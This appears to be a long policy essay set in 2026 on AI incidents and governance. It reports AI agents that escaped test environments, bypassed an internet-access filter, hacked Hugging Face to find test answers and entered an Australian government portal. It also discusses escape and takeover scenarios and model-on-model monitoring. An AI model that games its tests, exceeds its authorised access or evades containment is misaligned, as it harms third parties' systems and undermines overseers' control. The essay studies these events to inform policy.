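On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. A broader pause followed. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training through rewards, meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August.

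These delays hurt OpenAI somewhat, but they were short. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

On 20 September, another agent, this one in a training run, bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the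 decision to the company itself.

A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the best evidence that the incidents changed behaviour, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a fault like the one behind the summer's break-ins.

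The September escape became public within five days, while Australia had waited twelve weeks to learn of the Medicare incident. OpenAI had become much quicker to disclose a failure, but two months after the Hugging Face attack it had still not managed to keep its agents off the internet.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests with outside companies and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

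### The promise that Anthropic dropped

No published promise had required Anthropic to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, had previously committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, five months before the incidents came to light, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

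Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one has less influence over what happens. The argument is serious, and Yudkowsky had made much the same one about careful companies. Critics thought Anthropic had kept its promise only until it became inconvenient. The newsletter Transformer (February 2026) titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

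A voluntary promise may be worth little. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and breaking a promise to pause would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. Without the promise, the company pauses only if it expects carrying on to cause it more than $5 billion of harm. With the promise, it pauses if it expects more than $4 billion. The promise matters only when the company's own estimate falls between those two figures. If a close race doubles the cost of a pause but not the cost of breaking the promise, even a company that has made the promise will carry on until it expects more than $9 billion of harm. A company that can publish a new version of its policy may not even lose the $1 billion.

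The rule also requires a pause only from a developer with a significant lead. If five developers adopt it while within a month or two of one another, none has to pause. The rule would apply mainly to a developer far ahead of the rest, which would lose the least by pausing.

In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would not have kept protected nobody, and saying so openly lets governments plan for what the company will really do. The events of the summer also showed that developers sometimes pause without having promised to. But they paused only after their models had broken into real systems, while customers and politicians were watching, and mostly for a few weeks. The old pledge was supposed to bring about a pause before any harm occurred and keep it in place until the safeguards were ready. Only that kind of pause would help with a failure that nobody could correct afterwards.

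### What governments have done since

Australia has gone furthest in responding, though most of its response is still a plan. In September, CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments had to review the security of their outdated computer systems. On 12 October, the parliamentary committee that had questioned Kwon sent the prime minister early advice that included placing independent experts inside AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

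The government's own rapid review followed on 10 November with 18 recommendations, all of which Albanese accepted. The review says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is more cautious than CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which said AI companies would have to report rogue models immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government intends to introduce a law in 2027, with a new regulator that could test models and impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

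The government did not publish its findings, so other countries can copy the review's recommendations but cannot learn much about the mistakes that led to them. This is a serious drawback because those countries use the same models.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but nobody has tested that in court. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent such harm. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do when they report their mistakes to NASA.

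In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, but it does not license AI models or approve their training. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

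### How much comfort to take

Someone who trusts existing institutions can find considerable support in how these incidents were handled. The known harm was small, and the developers admitted to break-ins that the victims had missed. One developer's disclosure led another to search its records, and OpenAI then withheld a model that showed a similar fault. People learned from failures they could survive, much as Wildavsky would have hoped.

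But the safeguards deserve little credit for how little harm was done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gained administrator-level control over part of its system. They used it to look for test answers, but agents with a more destructive aim could have done much more harm with the same access. The agent in the Medicare portal could create files as well as read them. In both cases, the outcome depended more on what the agents were trying to do than on anyone's ability to stop them.

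The discoveries also depended uncomfortably on one another. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had made an announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during the review it began after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July might have led to the same discoveries even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But that alarm went off because agents had also attacked OpenAI's network, and the agent in Australia had set off no such alarm.

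For failures like these, an institution that notices after two months and then improves may be good enough, but it would be much too slow for a system that could copy itself or do permanent harm within days. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said in November that AI had cut the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email about the weakness in the Medicare portal had gone unnoticed for more than three times those ten hours.

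## Preparing for failures that prevention misses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all failed to keep their models inside test environments in 2026, and no regulator caught the failures first. Some writers expect every institution to miss some failures, so they would judge governance partly by how well society copes afterwards. Casper, for example, calls for disaster preparedness. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is safer regardless of which company's model caused the outage or whether anyone predicted it.

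Under this approach, regulators could miss a failure without dooming everyone. But it requires enough time to prepare and a society that can still recover.

### Slow adoption and the case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be time to prepare. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws adjust. Each step can go only so fast. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

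Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness. Even in less dangerous work, AI can be widely available but lightly used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

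Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree on what AI will become, so they look for policies that help whoever turns out to be right. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- Strengthening society generally, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge that later defences will need, such as technical expertise in government.
- Preparing for particular dangers with early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
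- Spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave a few companies in control and make everyone depend on the same few models. If someone then stole a restricted model or built one as capable, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

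The argument for the first three groups is strong, but it is compatible with restriction. A government can pay for hospital backups and also require a licence to train the largest models. Only the fourth group, whose value depends on AI being normal, directly conflicts with restriction.

### Whether adoption has stayed slow

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot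 for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably counted different uses, since "clinical decisions" can include checking a dose.

In the AI Futures Project's view, doctors matter less than AI developers, governments and armed forces. A hospital's caution does not slow a developer that uses AI to build its next model.

By May 2026, AI had not yet upended the wider economy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their view of the labour market. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Broad figures like these could still miss rapid change in a few companies.

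Developers have moved much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of research. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor so far seem right about the wider economy but wrong about developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide places the risks at the stage where people deploy AI, when hospitals, regulators and courts have many chances to intervene. But the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing or training models, before any of those institutions could intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent that can reach the internet is already deployed in every way that matters, but that would mean deployment can begin inside a developer's own data centre, where the outside checks they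 rely on do not operate. They also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one.

Slow adoption of AI offers no protection against criminals, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their reply to Thompson. A gang does not have to retrain its staff or satisfy a regulator before it attacks. Thompson thought AI's dangers justified exceptional government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the danger of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

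Narayanan and Kapoor find some reassurance in the history of computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of strange inputs until it crashes, finding faults on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. But a transition can still be bad, as it was in the early years of the internet, when teenagers were able to take down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in protecting them.

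### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out a method for finding such protections. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops an AI system, others gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy targets the first two stages. Adaptation takes the available AI as given and addresses the last three, much as a city builds sea walls while others try to cut carbon emissions.

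The table applies the method to criminals who use AI to attack a power company.

| Approach | Aim | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer attacks | Make staff contact details harder to find; agree with other countries to prosecute hackers |
| Defend | Fewer successful attacks | Train staff to recognise fraudulent emails; use AI to find weaknesses; require a colleague's approval for sensitive access |
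| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Keep spare equipment; rehearse repairs; compensate customers |

The benefits multiply. Suppose power companies face 40 serious attacks a year, a quarter succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The yearly loss is $200 million. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence cuts the success rate to 10%, and faster repair cuts the cost of each success to $8 million, the loss falls to

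20 × 0.1 × $8 million = $16 million.

Together, the three measures in this example remove 92% of the loss, though none is close to perfect. Cheap AI could quickly undo much of that gain. If it raised the number of attacks tenfold, the loss would rise to $160 million even with all three in place.

A shared weakness could also undo much of the gain. For example, the attackers might disable the computers that hold the repair plans. A company could print the plans and store its spare parts at a site with no connection to the network, which would cost little compared with a week without electricity.

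Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as a way to generate ideas and do not claim that particular measures would work. They also do not want adaptation to replace controls on AI itself, but they argue that those controls will weaken as more people become able to build powerful systems. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

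### The time between discovery and wide availability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the same fall in cost to distinguish between controlling whichever models are most advanced and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Few organisations can build the most advanced models because they keep getting more expensive, but the cost of any fixed ability keeps falling. If the cost of building a model that takes $100 million today fell tenfold every two years, it would be $100,000 in six years.

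She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would use the time before a dangerous AI ability spreads to prepare for it. Her "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when it is widely available. Better forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can delaying the release of models that have the ability.

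Its length depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights and remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse requests or cut off a customer. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by "at most a few months". Equally capable models take longer to reach home computers. Toner writes that a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

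If "a few months" means three to six, and developers can foresee a dangerous ability six months before they build it, the buffer is nine to twelve months. Without that foresight, it is three to six. The estimate is rough because open models' lag in hacking may be longer or shorter than their lag in general ability. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would end the buffer at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

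Some useful preparations take only a few months. Developers can give hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used software early access to a new model, so that these organizations can find and repair weaknesses before criminals find them. Hospitals can make offline backups and rehearse working without computers. Governments can prepare for biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment and requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Replacing a power grid's old control systems or developing a universal flu vaccine would take years, so that work has to start before anyone identifies a specific threat.

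How fast people fix faults may matter even more than how long they have to fix them. Suppose a new model reveals 10,000 serious faults in hospital software. If hospitals fix half of the remaining faults each month, 625 are left after four months and about 20 after nine. If they fix only a tenth each month, about 6,600 are left after four months and 3,900 after nine. The slower hospitals would gain less from five extra months than from fixing half of the remaining faults each month.

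Toner acknowledges that her plan has limits. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not like humanity's chances. She also favours briefly delaying the release of dangerous abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that restricting access can help for a while. Their dispute is with people who want to restrict access indefinitely.

### Why companies prepare too little

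The buffer is useful only if somebody pays for the preparation. Mengesha argues that companies will not pay for enough of it, because preparedness is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute.

Suppose ten AI companies could each contribute $10 million to a joint emergency team, and each contribution would save every one of the ten $3 million. If all ten contributed, each would spend $10 million and save $30 million. But a company's own contribution saves it only $3 million, so each does better by leaving the others to pay, and nobody sets up the team.

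A company also has reasons to keep its emergency plans vague. A manager who has promised to shut down a model at a stated warning sign cannot later decide that the sign was ambiguous. False alarms annoy customers and make staff less likely to respond to a real one. Someone also has to keep watching for the warning signs for years, even if nothing happens.

Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players can pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know how much they need to pay, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the danger. AI developers face similar uncertainty because nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous.

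Robust decision making, which Mengesha favours, could help here. For example, a government facing a model that is very good at hacking could spend a given sum on either restricting access to the model or repairing vulnerable systems. The table gives invented losses for each option in two possible futures.

| Policy | Open models catch up in 18 months | Open models catch up in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
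| Restrict access | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Repair systems | $5 billion | $6 billion |

An official who gives the slower future a 70% chance expects to lose $5 billion with restriction and $5.3 billion with repairs, and so chooses restriction. A colleague who puts the chance at 65% would choose repairs. They could argue about the difference for months. Analysts using robust decision making would point out that repairs never cost more than $6 billion, while restriction fails badly if open models catch up quickly. They might recommend repairs now, or restriction with a firm plan to switch if the gap narrows.

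Even a full analysis, with hundreds of futures instead of two, would leave out any future nobody thought of. Officials would also have to decide how much weight to give a very unlikely future with an enormous loss, which is the question that already divides people over AI.

### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha's main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry that would be run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing membership would first write a library of scenarios. In one example, a model copies itself out of a developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

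AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific action if a specific sign of danger appears. Each would also list the resources set aside for that action. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. It might find that a cloud company will suspend the escaped model's accounts only at an agency's request, while the agency plans to wait for the developer's full report. Although each plan looks sensible alone, together they could leave the model running for days.

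The participants would next rehearse the scenario and correct their plans. A drill would quickly reveal mundane problems, such as an emergency inbox that nobody checks at weekends. The panel would also revise its scenarios based on the results of drills and real incidents.

The government could encourage serious plans by offering lighter regulation, public computing resources or government contracts to companies that file good ones. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger it had set occurred. If acting would cost the company $500 million, a $20 million bond would change little by itself, but a public promise and the threat of losing government contracts would add to the pressure.

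Mengesha calls the proposal tentative, and it remains untested. Companies might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. The industry could also influence the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. He still thinks a small version is worth starting, with a few scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Trying this would take few resources, and failing in an exercise would do far less damage than failing in a real emergency.

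The registry would not fix weak institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with resilience in general. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and they say the US government is not known for doing this well. But resilience is easier to build in parts than a ban. If half the country's hospitals prepare, their patients benefit even if the other half do nothing.

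### When nobody is left to recover

Resilience requires survivors who can rebuild. Most cyberattacks, frauds and power cuts leave such survivors, as did the break-ins of 2026. After an attack on one country's grid, for example, engineers can repair the equipment and other countries can send help.

An engineered pandemic is a harder case. Masks, vaccines and early detection could save many lives, and some people would probably survive even a terrible outbreak. But if too many doctors, drivers and factory workers fell ill together, the survivors might be unable to distribute vaccines. These measures would be most reliable if regions could produce essential goods and keep services running on their own.

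People would survive a gradual loss of control to AI, but they might not have the power to reverse it. Banks, companies and ministries could each hand over decisions for good reasons, until nobody remembered how to take them back. People could resist this by keeping staff trained and practising without the AI, but only while they still had enough authority to insist on it.

There is no remedy for extinction or a successful takeover by a superintelligence. Toner excludes takeover from her argument and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help with it. Preparation can still help before that point, if there is some warning. An escaped system would need computers, money and perhaps human accomplices, all of which are harder to get when networks are well defended and banks are alert. These obstacles might stop a system not much more capable than today's, but nobody can say whether they would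 stop a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers knew they had seven years to measure the orbit, while nobody knows whether research on misalignment will finish before a dangerous system exists.

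This uncertainty matters most for the fourth group of measures, the wider spread of powerful AI. Suppose that releasing an advanced model openly helped hospitals and utilities defend themselves, but raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80,000 lives, not counting future generations. The better defences would have to save more lives than that to justify the release. Offline backups, rehearsed repairs and stocks of masks carry no such risk. Even someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has reason to support them, as long as they don't take money and attention away from preventing failures nobody could survive.

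## Halting or centralising development

Preparation doesn't help against a failure that nobody can recover from. Some writers therefore conclude that if institutions cannot govern superintelligence safely, nobody should build it yet, or only one closely guarded project should. Either plan would leave institutions with fewer judgements to get right, but somebody would have to enforce it against everyone else, perhaps for decades.

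### A ban and a draft treaty

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Countries would track every advanced chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The book he later wrote with Soares proposes a similar ban, and suggests that nobody should be allowed to publish research on more powerful methods, or to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

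Some of their colleagues at MIRI have turned the idea into a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

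The draft sets its main limits by the number of operations used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The upper limit is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

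To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Inspectors would watch the data centres with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. They would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking them is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

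The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's rough estimate, so monitoring them would be a large but not impossible task.

A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and might have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If it persisted, other countries could impose sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the treaty. The attackers would have to explain publicly what they were targeting, stop once the danger had passed, and take no territory. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over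 its large chip clusters or destroy them.

These procedures are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the only initial members of the treaty's council, which must agree unanimously before ordering a special inspection, so each could block a search of its own secret sites. Each would still have inspectors in the other's declared data centres, as well as its own spies and satellites. But if one found a hidden project in the other and sanctions failed, the remaining option would be to attack a nuclear-armed state.

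Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with small steps, such as hotlines between US and Chinese officials and an exchange of information about large data centres.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Better methods would steadily weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at *L* must fall to

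*L* / *r*ⁿ

after *n* years to block the same system. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold fall each year. At that rate a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to

10²⁶ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

after five years.

This would let unmonitored chips train far more capable systems. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶. Five years later they could train an equally capable system in about ten months, if they had enough memory. Anyone with half a million dollars could then train a system that had once required an enormous data centre.

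Nobody knows the rate with any precision. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a 60-fold fall each year. The table also includes a tenfold fall as an intermediate case.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after five years, starting from 10²⁶ | Years until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | 4 |
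| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 |

A 60-fold fall is very unlikely to continue for five years, but just over two years of it would put the system below the level at which the draft treaty requires any approval.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for newer models that match an older one's estimated ability with less training compute. The result depends on which tests are used to estimate ability and which models companies have built.

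The size of the training run seems to matter too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that in tiny runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements it tested made training only about eight times as efficient. An earlier study put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold. Most of the difference comes from improvements that help large runs far more than small ones. The most important, the transformer design behind today's language models, gave an estimated 352-fold gain at around 10²² operations, although Scher and colleagues cite a gain of only 7.2-fold.

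If small training runs benefit less, small groups with few chips are less of a threat than the average rate suggests. But the draft treaty lets anyone train with up to 10²² operations, and the gains appear to become very large at about that size. A single invention can also bring several years' progress at once, leaving officials no time to lower the limit gradually.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well as compute. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Progress would surely slow if the leading companies stopped looking for better methods and could no longer run large experiments, so extrapolating today's rate would overstate progress during a halt.

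However, a long halt would need progress to slow almost to nothing. Suppose the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations had to block a system that would take 10²⁶ to train today, and had to do so for 30 years. The compute needed to train that system could then fall by a factor of no more than about 1.17 a year, whereas it now falls by a factor of at least 3. Large secret laboratories might be easy enough to find, but a few people with ordinary computers could also make a discovery, and one that leaked could never be taken back.

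The restrictions would be far less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to control how people used small clusters as well as who trained new models. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because training produces many copies, a leading open model fits in about a terabyte of storage, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A halt therefore has to begin before such a model exists, and nobody can say exactly when one will.

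### If dangerous AI became easy to build

If methods kept improving, home computers would eventually be enough to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

Bostrom explored that kind of world in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot un-invent a technology once they have discovered it.

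His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No global authority can reliably make states cooperate.
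- People have such varied motives that at least a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. Survivors could rebuild after many such disasters.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Ordinary policing would have failed. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still lose eight cities. Catastrophe could also come without malice, if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever country struck first, or if billions of people each did a little harm that added up. Stopping those disasters would take an authority able to restrain states.

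Bostrom considers several remedies, including limits on technology and attempts to change people's motives, but thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an official whenever somebody seems to be making a forbidden weapon. He does not recommend building this system, and warns that a despot could abuse such powers. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

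Training advanced AI still takes rare chips and a great deal of money, so few people can do it. Supporters of a halt want to keep it that way. They argue that monitoring several thousand researchers and a few chip factories now could save governments from having to monitor everyone's computer later. This is a good argument if the restrictions work, but if they only delay the spread of knowledge, the world could end up with both kinds of surveillance.

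### Who would hold the power

A central project would let some development continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project as well as a long moratorium, and lists avoiding authoritarianism among the unanswered questions. A single project would have competitors abroad but none at home, and its government could guard it more heavily than several companies could guard themselves.

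In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes four ways a race between countries could end. The countries could stop, either by agreement or because somebody forces them to; one country could win and disable the others' projects; the countries could destroy one another's ability to compete; or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. A national project aims to win and disable the others, and its rivals would know that. Aguirre therefore thinks no institution today could house such a project without inviting immediate attack.

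That may be too strong, since the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project from spies and copied its work instead of attacking it. But theft would still defeat the project's purpose by ending central control of the model. If the United States and China ran one project together, neither would have to fear losing to the other, though everyone else would have to trust both.

Casper, who expects AI to spread, doubts that any small coalition should have such power. He also doubts that one could get it, because power is deeply embedded in global structures that are hard to overthrow. If he is right, neither a halt nor a central project could last.

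In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group has defined existential risk according to its own values, including a view of humanity's technological future that most people may not share. They want democratic deliberation to be central to decisions about these dangers. The draft treaty fits that ideal poorly, because its council could change the rules for everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed, while other members could only submit recommendations.

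Companies that race to build superintelligence have not asked the public either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The petition is not itself a public vote, but requiring public support would give the public a say it lacks now.

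Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, objects to broad restrictions in a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He points out that measures against one danger can make another worse. Limiting advanced models to a few trusted organisations might keep them from terrorists, but it could also help a government dominate its citizens. He wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary people to have strong AI systems to keep watch on those in power. He accepts narrow safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For instance, he would have models refuse to help with biological weapons, mainly to gain time for better vaccines and early detection.

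Barak is relaxed about a wider ban partly because of how he thinks today's models fail. He describes their misalignment as "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or break rules to finish it but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. One model can therefore monitor another without the two conspiring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description fairly well, since they were looking for answers to their tests, but their attack also shows how much harm a bounded failure can do. Barak concedes that real scheming could emerge in more capable systems, but he expects to see warning signs first.

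The disagreement with MIRI is largely about those signs. Limiting only measurable risks makes sense if the measurements come in time. Scher and colleagues think they may not, because nobody has a reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Barak's rule would then allow the one system it needed to stop. MIRI's rule has the opposite fault, since it could forbid many harmless systems for decades because of a danger nobody had measured.

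Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a treaty that centralises chips and tracks researchers, but they think the race to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of concentrating power. If someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. A universal ban would prevent anyone from gaining that control.

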